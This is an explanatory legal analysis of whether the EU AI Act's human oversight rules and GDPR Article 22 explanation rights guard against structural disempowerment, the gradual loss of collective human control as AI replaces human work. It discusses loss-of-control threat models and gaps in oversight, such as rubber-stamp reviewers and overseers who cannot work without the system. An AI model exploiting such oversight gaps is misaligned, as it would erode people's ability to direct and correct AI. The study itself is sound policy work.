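# Do human oversight and explanation rules in AI law protect collective human control?

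## Structural disempowerment and what a legal safeguard against it must do

Data protection and artificial intelligence (AI) laws in Europe, and in a growing number of countries elsewhere, contain two kinds of rules meant to keep people involved when machines make or prepare decisions. Human oversight rules require those who build or use certain AI systems to assign people who can monitor the system, understand its output, and override or stop it. Explanation rules entitle people to learn how some decisions about them were made. The best-known examples are in two European Union regulations. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions about people that are made without meaningful human involvement. The AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those used for credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits.

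Legislators wrote these rules with individuals in mind, such as people applying for a loan or a job. Some AI researchers now worry that people could collectively lose the ability to steer the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human judgement and work in many separate places. They usually call this gradual disempowerment. "Structural disempowerment" suits the legal question better, because the speed of the loss matters less to a lawyer than the fact that it happens in institutions and markets and may not show up as a wrong done to anyone in particular. It is far from obvious that rules against harm to individuals can also prevent this loss. Lawyers who study oversight and researchers who study disempowerment seldom discuss each other's work, so much of the comparison has to start from the texts themselves.

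### Why societal systems serve people, and how they might stop

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a machine-learning conference paper, gives a short version of the disempowerment hypothesis, which dates from January 2025. It starts from the question of why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is explicit alignment, the deliberate acts by which people direct these systems, such as voting or choosing what to buy. The other part is implicit alignment, which comes from need. A system that cannot run without human work and thought has to keep the people who supply them reasonably healthy and willing, whatever its leaders intend. For example, an army needs soldiers who will obey, and a treasury that relies on income tax needs people in work.

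AI that can do the same work better or more cheaply removes the need for people to do it. This directly weakens implicit alignment. If software does a ministry's clerical work and taxes on the software owners' profits fund the ministry, the state depends less on clerks and wage-earners and has one less reason to heed them. Explicit alignment also weakens, though less directly. People can still vote and buy things, but a household without wages has little influence through its purchases, and AI systems that supply a voter's news and arguments help shape that vote. A government also risks less by ignoring a vote when it no longer needs the voters for anything else.

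Losses in one domain then spread to the others. Wealth buys influence over what people read and what legislatures do, and people's beliefs affect how they spend and vote. These links can weaken a statute meant to fix the problem. If a parliament tries to protect human employment, the firms that gain from replacing workers can fund lobbying and publicity against the protection, and they have more money to spend as they replace more people.

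Structural disempowerment could happen without anyone intending it. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (October 2026) gives the example of a hammer maker that employs line workers, managers, and supply, marketing and accounts teams. A technology company then starts selling robots that make hammers far faster and AI agents that can run the business side. Buying them would be an ordinary decision for the owner, and for each owner who later does the same. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts catastrophic risks by their features, classes this risk as unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear, with no single agent or defining event behind it. This classification is useful for describing the hypothesis but adds no evidence for it, because the paper's causal chart follows an existing disempowerment scenario.

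Kulveit and colleagues think that the loss could become effectively irreversible, and that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. The second claim matters for laws that regulate AI one system at a time. Their argument is about mechanisms, and nobody has yet tested it against data on a whole society. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is among the works that criticize it.

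### A refused loan, and a lending policy that nobody sets

Two invented cases from banking show how far the collective loss can lie from an individual one.

A bank's credit model refuses a woman a loan because it has matched her with someone else's unpaid debts. This is individual harm, meaning damage to the health, safety, rights or interests of an identifiable person. It happens at a specific time, and the bank can be held responsible. Oversight and explanation rules suit cases like this fairly well. An explanation of the refusal would expose the mismatch, and a competent reviewer could reverse the decision the same day. If the bank won't correct it, she can go to a regulator or a court.

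Suppose a country's banks hand lending over to AI systems over fifteen years. At first the models only score applicants. Later, other models decide how much each bank lends to farms, housing or small manufacturers, and adjust those amounts in response to competitors' models. Every bank still employs reviewers who can overturn any refusal, applicants receive accurate reasons, and the error rate is lower than it ever was under human loan officers. But no person sets lending policy any more. If credit for farms dries up, nobody will have chosen that outcome, and no director can say with much confidence how to reverse it, because the staff who understood the business have retired. The farmers cannot point to a wrongful decision, and there may not have been one.

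Correct individual decisions and collective human control can exist without each other. Banking sectors under close human direction have often refused loans wrongly, and a sector can make every individual decision correctly after people have stopped steering it. A government can therefore learn almost nothing from a fall in wrongful refusals about whether the public still has a say over credit.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and treats it as always relative to who holds it and at what level. In the second country, the reviewers control single refusals, and the banks may even control their models, in the sense that the models pursue the returns the banks want. But the public can no longer set or reset the goals of the credit system. Chin and colleagues distinguish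 losing control of AI systems from losing the ability to influence the world in desired ways, and they argue that people can lose influence without any AI gaining control. Collective human control is the ability of people together to direct and correct the systems they live under through institutions, markets and politics, so it belongs to this higher level of influence.

The hypothesis implies that the state's control over lending would weaken too, even though such a country would presumably still have bank supervisors and a parliament able to pass laws on farm credit. A supervisor who relies on the same kind of model, in a ministry where no one has ever made a loan, has legal authority but may not know how to use it.

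### Rules for the refused loan

European drafters had a case close to the refused loan in mind from early on. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) traces the European rules to the French Data Protection Act of 1978, which prohibited automated court decisions and, with exceptions, other automated decisions with legal effect for an individual. Article 15 of the European Data Protection Directive of 1995 took up the idea. It gave every person a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or significant effects that rests solely on automated processing meant to evaluate "certain personal aspects" of them, including creditworthiness (Bygrave, 2000, *Minding the machine*). Another provision gave people a right to know the logic behind such decisions, a forerunner of today's rights to an explanation. According to the directive's preamble, the object of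 data protection laws is to protect fundamental rights and freedoms, notably privacy (European Union, 1995). Article 22 of the GDPR succeeded Article 15, and *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) gives its original purpose as protecting people from treatment as mere objects.

The collective worry was already partly present in 1990. In a passage that Bygrave quotes, the European Commission defended its first draft on the ground that profiling by powerful institutions "deprives the individual of the capacity to influence decision-making processes within those institutions". It also feared that officials would defer to the machine's apparent objectivity and abdicate their own responsibilities. With "people" in place of "the individual", this is close to what Kulveit and colleagues wrote 35 years later. But the remedy was a right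 for one person against one decision. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes a similar turn in more recent law on both sides of the Atlantic, where anxiety about power shifting from human to machine decision-makers has led to an individual claim to have a human decide. In a later chapter, *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, Bygrave counts threats to the health of wider society among the effects of automated decisions, and judges the GDPR's provisions on such decisions too narrow a framework on their own.

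### Four tests

Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies, which Chin and colleagues summarise as estimating disempowerment, preventing excessive AI influence and strengthening human influence. As stated, these are policy goals, and a lawyer could not use them to decide whether a particular article of a statute helps. The four tests that follow, called aim, trigger, necessity and cost, are this reference's own. They come from working back through the hypothesis and asking, at each step, what a legal rule would need to interrupt the process.

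Aim concerns the harm that a rule targets. People can lose collective control even when each of them is treated correctly, so an enforcer who looks only for harm to identifiable people will miss the loss. The text of a law usually gives a first indication of its aim. Article 14 of the AI Act, which *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) reprints, states that oversight shall aim to prevent or minimise risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". It is debatable whether fundamental rights include a people's joint capacity to govern itself. A rule aimed at other harms can still protect collective control, because rules often do good that their drafters didn't foresee, but its aim affects what regulators look for and how courts resolve doubtful cases.

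The trigger test concerns what event brings a rule into play and who can rely on it. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) breaks the GDPR's Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, based solely on automated data processing, with legal or similarly significant effects for the person concerned. Fully automated credit scoring is a standard example. Taken as a whole, the fifteen-year change in the banking country meets none of these conditions, although thousands of loan decisions along the way might meet all of them. The same focus on individuals appears outside Europe. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys laws that restrict solely automated decisions in many jurisdictions and reports that all of them protect the subjects of those decisions, very often through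 a right to request human review afterwards. A rule that passed this test would respond to an aggregate, such as the share of a sector's lending that no person directs, or would let some body act for the public without first finding a victim.

The test most specific to the hypothesis is whether a rule keeps human judgement and work necessary to the system. Oversight rules do less to ensure this than one might expect. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets the AI Act as requiring that a human be able to override a high-risk system, but not that one be present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) analyses the concept of oversight and reaches a compatible conclusion, that an overseer is "not a necessary link in the default decision chain". If that is right, a bank could meet its duty with a small, capable team watching a system that can run without them. By contrast, a reserved human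 decision is one that the law requires a person to make, however well a machine could make it.

A person's presence in the decision chain does not by itself make their work necessary either. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* notes that the person may do little more than rubber-stamp, which preserves a job but no judgement. The CBS article uses "approvers" for what its sources fear people will become. Work that exists only because a statute requires it also gives workers leverage only while the statute lasts, unlike work that the system needs. Much of the disagreement over whether existing rules suffice is about whether elections and legislation can keep institutions responsive without help from implicit alignment. People who think they can will care much less about this test.

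A legal safeguard must also last once it becomes expensive. A duty to keep human credit officers costs little while they lend about as well as the models do. Once the models lend better, every bank faces competitive pressure to drop the officers, and every country whose banks compete abroad faces pressure to drop the duty. The hypothesis predicts trouble at this point in particular, because the parties who would gain from repeal are also those whose wealth and influence have been growing. The test therefore includes whether firms comply, whether legislators keep the rule, and whether regulators go on enforcing it once costs rise.

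There is little direct evidence yet on how much of a burden these rules impose. The AI Act's duties for the listed high-risk uses have been postponed to 2 December 2027, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* records. Data protection law has a longer history, but *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that the GDPR's predecessor provision was rarely applied in practice. That provision therefore had little chance to become a burden.

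One rule can do badly on some of these tests and well on others. The French prohibition of 1978 on automated court decisions protects the individual before the court, so it looks unpromising on aim and trigger as a safeguard for collective control. But as long as a country keeps such a prohibition, it has to continue training and paying judges and tolerating their opinions, however good the machines become.

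## What the EU AI Act requires of human overseers

The French rule of 1978 kept human judges in place by forbidding automated replacements. The AI Act contains very few bans of this kind. Its method comes from European product safety law, under which a manufacturer checks a toy or a machine against legal requirements before selling it. The Act treats human oversight mainly as something that a system's design must make possible. A second, shorter duty requires whoever uses the system at work to put suitable people in charge of overseeing it.

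The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, mostly changed the timetable and did not change the wording of either oversight duty. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows no change to Article 14, which governs human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy consolidated at 27 July 2026, has no amendment marks either. Article 26, which binds users, also kept its wording on oversight.

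### Which systems count as high-risk

The oversight duties cover only high-risk systems, and a system can enter that category in two ways. The first is by being a product, or a safety component of one, that existing EU law requires an independent body to assess before sale. *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the laws on toys, machinery and medical devices as examples. The Omnibus now allows the Commission to limit the Act's oversight requirements for some of these products, where their own safety law protects people at least as well.

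An AI system can also be classed as high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The listed uses include screening job applicants, deciding who gets into a university, watching candidates during an exam, scoring a person's creditworthiness and keeping a water supply running safely. The Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the oversight rules by Laux and Ruschemeier (2025).

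Under Article 6(3), a listed use is not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. The provider makes this assessment itself, documents it and registers the system, and no authority has to check it first. Systems that profile individuals can never use the exemption. Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in one of the exempting conditions, which covers tools that look for patterns in past decisions and that the provider does not intend to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. People may over-rely on such a tool whatever the provider intended, but the Act's safeguard against over-reliance protects only the overseers of high-risk systems. They suggest making providers check that safeguard before claiming the exemption.

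An AI system stays on the Act's high-risk list even if a person is involved in its decisions. *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a post on the legal blog Data Protection Report, quotes the Commission's draft guidelines as stating that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that a reviewer changes neither the system's purpose nor the area in which it operates. A bank therefore can't avoid the rules by hiring someone to approve its model's refusals.

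In the hypothetical banking cases, the model that refuses a woman a loan is plainly high-risk. The models that divide a bank's lending between farms, housing and small manufacturers probably are not, because the credit entry in Annex III concerns the creditworthiness of natural persons. The Commission can add uses within the eight areas if they threaten health, safety or fundamental rights as seriously as those already listed. It must consider how widely people use a system and how much the people affected depend on its output. These criteria extend beyond individual cases, but the Commission can use them only to establish a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

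The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not affect whether an army continues to need soldiers who will obey.

### How the duties divide

The provider, who develops a system and places it on the market, has most of the obligations. It must run a risk management process, test the system, document it, build in automatic logging, and write instructions for use that describe the oversight measures. The deployer, who uses the system professionally, must follow those instructions, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even in normal use, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires employers to tell workers before using such a system on them, and deployers to inform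 people when a listed system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

A company becomes the provider of someone else's high-risk system if it puts its own brand on the system or substantially modifies it. Data Protection Report gives the example of a firm that creates an agent to sift CVs.

A financial institution satisfies the deployer's monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules that financial services law already imposes on it. The monitoring of AI systems used in lending therefore depends largely on rules written outside the AI Act for other purposes.

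### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use, with suitable interface tools where needed. This wording supports the interpretation in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that no person has to be present, although an enforcer could rely on the word "effectively" to demand more. Laux and Ruschemeier treat effectiveness as the legal standard for the whole article.

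Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights from risks that may emerge when people use the system as intended, or misuse it in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters most where these risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, so it serves partly to catch problems that good data and testing do not prevent.

Article 1 gives reasonable support for reading collective control into this aim, but the surrounding text limits that reading. Article 1 says the fundamental rights that the Act protects are those in the EU Charter, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". If the fundamental rights in Article 14 also include democracy, an overseer's task could in principle include guarding against a loss of democratic control. However, Article 14(2) concerns risks that emerge from the use of *a* system,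 and Article 6(3) ties whether a system is high-risk to the fundamental rights "of natural persons". Under Article 9(3), the provider's risk management covers only risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. A country's gradual loss of people who understand lending is hard to describe as a design flaw in any particular credit model. The duties do not yet apply, so no court has settled the point.

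Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as a feature that holds back any refusal based on contradictory data until someone clears it. The provider can also specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a weekly check on a sample of refusals. Either type may be enough on its own, and in both cases the provider decides what oversight should consist of.

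Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
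- intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state, with a "stop" button or something similar

A reviewer of the refused loan who had all five abilities could spot the mismatched debts and reverse the decision. But the five abilities don't address the fifteen-year change in lending, because each belongs to an individual overseeing one system, and none includes being able to do the work without it. Once a bank has lost the staff who knew how to lend, its overseer can still press the stop button, but lending will stop too, and somebody will soon have to switch the system back on. Article 14 requires a safe halt but not a way to carry on afterwards, and Article 15, on robustness, mentions backup plans only as something a provider may include.

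Paragraph 5 is the exception because it makes people a necessary part of the process. It covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. Annex III, extracted in Statewatch's *Annex I*, excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. According to the European Commission's *Biometrics*, the category includes searching media archives for the faces or voices of chosen public figures. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each verify it separately. The system's logs must also identify them.

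The two-person rule does not apply to biometric identification systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate. A police force can't make that judgement for itself, but legislators can exempt some of the technology's most obvious users. Even then, the police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output, whether it scans a public place live or searches recordings later. One officer confirming the match might satisfy that rule, which sets no standard for how carefully the officer must look.

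### The deployer's side

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A bank's reviewer who can technically reverse a refusal but would have to justify every reversal to a sales manager arguably lacks that authority. Article 26(3) leaves deployers some discretion, however, by preserving their "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when they implement the measures that the provider has indicated.

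The Omnibus weakened a related rule on competence. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. It now requires them to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, without having to guarantee any specific level in any individual. The duty to choose competent overseers for high-risk systems remains, but the people who work around those overseers may know less about AI.

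### Automation bias and who answers for it

Article 14 is, as far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. Their central finding is that the Act expressly obliges only providers to enable awareness of automation bias, although the bias occurs where deployers use the system, and many of its likely causes lie there too. Psychologists link it to tiredness, workload, training, task complexity, how accountable people feel for the outcome, and the social setting, as well as to interface design. The provider controls the interface and the instructions but can do little about a reviewer's workload.

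Laux and Ruschemeier base this part of their argument on research from settings such as aviation and medicine. They assume that automation bias has the same causes in the oversight of AI, which seems likely. As a legal remedy, they read the deployer's duty to provide competence, training and support together with Article 14, so that deployers must also enable awareness of automation bias to the extent that they control its causes. They call this reading plausible, but a deployer's lawyer would answer that legislators named automation bias in Article 14 and left it out of the article on deployers' duties.

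The awareness requirement is also weak. A provider could treat it as a duty to print a warning, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect some to do so. They argue that because oversight must be effective, measures must actually reduce over-reliance.

Proving a breach would be difficult even on that stronger reading. A single approved refusal shows almost nothing about whether the reviewer deferred to the machine, and an experiment that recreated the conditions would be expensive. The most practical evidence would probably be an expert's opinion on the working conditions, based for instance on time stamps showing how long reviewers spent on each case. It can also be hard to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from hiring, in which a provider sets a fairness threshold requiring that women be selected at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for men. The system picks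 four of ten men and three of ten women, a ratio of 75 per cent. An overseer who accepts the list has ignored a numerical warning, but the gap is only one person, and EU discrimination law has tended to depend more on context than on ratios. It is therefore hard to say whether the overseer deferred to the machine or made a sensible judgement.

Two points in their analysis bear more closely on collective control than anything in Article 14 itself. They suggest that the choice to name only automation bias could be read as a decision to tolerate human error as long as it doesn't shift decision-making power to AI systems, since wrongly accepting bad advice gives up human control in a way that wrongly rejecting good advice does not. They present this reading as their own reconstruction. The legislative history offers somewhat firmer evidence. A European Parliament opinion they quote includes a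 warning that keeping a human in the loop can end up giving AI more autonomy than its designers intended, and that people then "miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills", much as in the example of the retired loan officers. This passage was dropped from the final Act. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to record how often overseers disagree with a system, which would be the simplest way to detect a decline in human judgement across a sector.

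### Duties that the Act does not impose

The general oversight rules do not require a person to take the decision, and their wording implies that often nobody will. Article 3 includes "decisions" among the outputs of an AI system. Article 14 mentions automation bias "in particular" for systems that inform "decisions to be taken by natural persons", which implies that other high-risk systems do not. The only exceptions in the consolidated text are the biometric rules already described, and these only require people to confirm a match or forbid sole reliance on it. Article 14 therefore keeps human judgement necessary for one narrow technology but not for the rest of Annex III.

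The Act sets no minimum time for reviewing a case and no minimum number of overseers, except for biometric matches, where Article 14 requires two. Suppose a bank's model refuses 10,000 applications a day and three reviewers share them over an eight-hour shift. Each refusal would get less than nine seconds. A regulator could argue that this oversight is ineffective, that it is not commensurate with the risk, or that the reviewers lack the necessary support, and it might well win. But it would have to rely on the Act's general wording, and the deployer could point to its freedom to organise its own resources.

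For most high-risk uses, the oversight rules also do not address whether anyone should use the system at all. The overseer may decide not to use it "in any particular situation", a power better suited to a doubtful case than to a policy of automating lending. The provider's risk management ends when the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", and that judgement concerns the product. Suspension under Article 26 depends on a specific risk coming to light. Other parts of the Act do address whether to use a system. Article 5 prohibits some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring, and police generally need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority before they search a crowd with live facial recognition. Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out an impact assessment. Beyond these provisions, the Act presumes that people will adopt AI, and Article 1 lists promoting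 its uptake among the law's purposes. Article 2(11) does let Member States maintain or introduce rules that protect workers better when employers use AI.

### Standards and guidance on Article 14

Technical standards will define much of what "effective" means. Companies don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but those that do are presumed to comply with the law once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. The plan for the oversight standard has changed over the past year. In December 2025, AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), interim advice from Spain's AI supervisory agency, still referred to a future standard that would cover logging, transparency and human oversight together. By May 2026, the first part covered only logging, as CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows. The third part now covers only human oversight.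 DIN, the German standards body, published a draft of that part on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the English version of the draft.

The draft's table of contents suggests that it will fill some of the gaps, with headings on overload, the time available to react and testing for automation bias. These would go further than awareness. A provider might, for example, have to work out how many cases one person can handle. The draft also names three categories of oversight measure: continuous monitoring, intervention triggered by an alert, and retrospective review. If retrospective review alone can be enough for some systems, a model could decide first and a person could look later, which fits the reading of Article 14 as a rule that makes oversight possible. Laux and Ruschemeier wanted standards to refer to current research on how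 people work with AI, and to hold deployers accountable as well as providers. The draft may disappoint them on deployers. It contains clauses on measures that deployers carry out, but DIN describes it as primarily intended for organisations that place systems on the market or put them into service.

The Commission's guidance is further behind. The Act gave it until 2 February 2026 to explain which systems are high-risk, but a draft appeared on 19 May. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that separate guidelines on the obligations themselves would follow. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that such guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.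 For now, a bank deciding how many reviewers it needs can rely only on the text of Articles 14 and 26, a draft standard and its own lawyers' advice.

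## GDPR Article 22 and the European rights to an explanation

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions protect the "data subject", the person whom the data describe, while the AI Act's oversight duties apply to a system regardless of whom it affects. The GDPR rules bind the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes about a person without meaningful human involvement, and Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to information about how such a decision works. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation for people affected by decisions in which a high-risk system played some part.

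The GDPR rules have applied for eight years, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has interpreted them in two credit cases, so a bank's lawyer has more guidance on them than on Article 14 of the AI Act.

### The conditions of Article 22

Article 22(1) gives people the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right applies only when there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has such an effect.

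The GDPR does not define "decision". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA after the credit agency involved, the CJEU interpreted the word broadly to cover many kinds of act that may affect a person, including even the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.

The word "solely" causes more trouble because, read literally, it would let a controller escape the article by having an employee click "approve". Regulators and courts resisted that reading even before SCHUFA. The Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay*, a think tank analysis written while the AI Act was still a proposal, cites a Portuguese regulator's decision on exam-monitoring software and court cases about gun applicants in the Netherlands and jobseekers in Austria. It concludes that a decision may still count as solely automated even when a person has the power and competence to make the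 final choice, if that person lacks clear instructions or training on when to follow the system's recommendation.

Genuine human involvement therefore takes a decision out of Article 22 altogether, whereas under the AI Act a reviewer's presence leaves a system's high-risk status unchanged. Buying a system built to the standard of Article 14 of the AI Act does not take a decision out of Article 22, and the Future of Privacy Forum points out that a deployer that never organises any oversight may still breach Article 22.

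The remaining condition concerns the effect on the person. Recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles, gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. A court in Amsterdam, ruling on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, considered how sensitive the data were, whether the effects were temporary, whether they influenced the drivers' conduct or choices, and how much money was at stake. These are sensible measures of the effect on one driver, but they would not capture the effect of a model that moves a tenth of a bank's lending from farms to housing, because that model makes no decision about any particular person.

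### Three exceptions and the safeguards that come with them

A controller may take solely automated decisions in three situations.

- **Contract.** The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that some automated recruitment may qualify. Much depends on "necessary", since a lender with 10,000 applications a day will say that it could not manage otherwise, while a smaller competitor may be managing perfectly well.
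- **Law.** EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable measures to protect the person. Recital 71 mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion.
- **Explicit consent.** The person agrees to the automated decision.

Even when an exception applies, the controller can base a decision on sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or political opinions, only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest. It must also have suitable safeguards in place.

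Where the controller relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express a point of view, and a way to contest the decision. The article does not list these safeguards for decisions authorised by law, but the CJEU held that the authorising law must provide them too. That law must also respect the GDPR's general principles and its rules on when processing personal data is lawful. A parliament can therefore automate a great deal by statute, but it can't remove the appeal to a human being. Article 22 is weaker than the 1978 French rule on court decisions in that it allows such automation, which the French rule forbade.

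Article 22(3) provides for human intervention only after the machine has decided, and only when somebody asks for it. Suppose a bank automatically refuses 10,000 applications a day and one applicant in a hundred asks for a human review. The bank needs enough staff for 100 reviews a day, or fewer if applicants get used to being refused and stop asking. Those reviewers may exercise real judgement, so Article 22 keeps some human work necessary, but the amount depends on how many people ask for a review, not on how many decisions the bank makes.

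Consent raises a different difficulty. An applicant who agrees to an automated decision gives up a person's judgement of her own case. But if most applicants agree because the machine answers in two minutes, the bank will keep fewer loan officers, and after some years the applicants who refused may find nobody left who can judge their cases competently, an outcome to which no individual consented. This argument applies the disempowerment hypothesis to Article 22, and neither of the CJEU's credit judgments addresses it.

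### A prohibition or a right that the person must invoke

The wording of Article 22(1) leaves it uncertain whether people must object before its protection applies. If "right not to be subject" means a right to object, a bank can lawfully automate its loan decisions and exempt only the few customers who object. If it means a prohibition, the bank breaks the law with its first automated refusal, even if the customer never notices, unless one of the three exceptions applies.

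In SCHUFA the CJEU chose the second reading, holding that Article 22(1) lays down "a prohibition in principle" whose infringement individuals do not need to invoke. The judges supported this reading with the article's structure, which authorises automated decisions only in listed cases, and its purpose, which they described as protecting individuals against the particular risks that automated processing poses to their rights and freedoms.

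This makes the article more likely to pass the trigger test. A data protection authority can investigate a bank's whole lending operation without waiting for a refused applicant, and the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs for its tasks. But it would be looking for decisions that no exception covers. If every borrower has validly consented, a bank with fully automated lending passes, and so does a whole banking sector that lends this way. The purpose the CJEU identified is also individual, which counts against the article on aim.

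The prohibition may not last in this form either, since the Digital Omnibus on data, still under negotiation, would rewrite Article 22.

### SCHUFA and the score that decides

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information on people's creditworthiness. It groups a person with others who have similar characteristics and uses the group's past behaviour to predict the probability that the person will, for example, repay a loan. This probability is the person's score.

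A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and requested the erasure of entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods in broad terms. It refused to disclose which elements it had taken into account or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy, and said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the legal question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

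The CJEU said there would be a gap in legal protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic to OQ because it had decided nothing, and the bank generally could not explain it because it lacked the information. The court closed the gap by treating the score as the decision. It accepted the undisputed point that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. To establish the score's effect, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

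In the Schufa case, the court held that a credit agency's automated calculation of a person's ability to pay is an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with that person. Before the ruling, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, authorities and courts had generally not regarded predictions and recommendations as fully automated decisions. *The Schufa ruling*, a MediaLaws commentary, interprets the judgment as covering more than fully automated processes. That interpretation seems right, because the test is how heavily the lender relies on the score, even if an employee enters the refusal by hand.

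The ruling did not settle whether OQ would win. The Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether German law authorised the scoring, which it seriously doubted because the German provision regulated the use of scores but not their creation. Without a valid exception, SCHUFA's scoring would be unlawful. How credit scoring changed afterwards is relevant to the wider dispute over whether the existing rules are enough.

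It is unclear how strongly a third party must draw on a score. A bank that follows the score in "almost all cases" is an easy example, but one that departs from it in 20 per cent of cases could plausibly argue that its own staff decide. Because that argument would depend on numbers, SCHUFA gives banks and agencies a reason to record how often people disagree with a system, which the AI Act's oversight rules do not. The GDPR makes controllers responsible for demonstrating that they process data lawfully, so a bank or an agency claiming that people really decide may need such a record to prove it. This is an inference, as the judgment itself does not order anyone to keep these records. An authority that collected the figures from every lender would have a rough measure of how much human judgement remained in consumer credit.

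### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the content of an explanation

Article 22(3) does not mention explanations. Recital 71 does, but recitals help interpret a law's articles and create no duties on their own, so lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. They looked for it mainly in Article 15(1)(h), which lets a person ask the controller for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, as well as the decision's significance and envisaged consequences.

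The CJEU answered the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. A mobile operator refused the contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B sued, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019, when an Austrian court found that it had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

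The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, declared that D&B had already done enough, although the company had added nothing since the ruling. CK went to court again. The second court appointed an expert, who thought that D&B should disclose at least the personal data used for each factor, the mathematical formula, CK's value on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check the result, D&B would also have to supply a list of scores produced under the same rule over the six months before and after hers. The court had reason to want such checks, because the score that D&B had sent CK showed very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal apparently showed the opposite.

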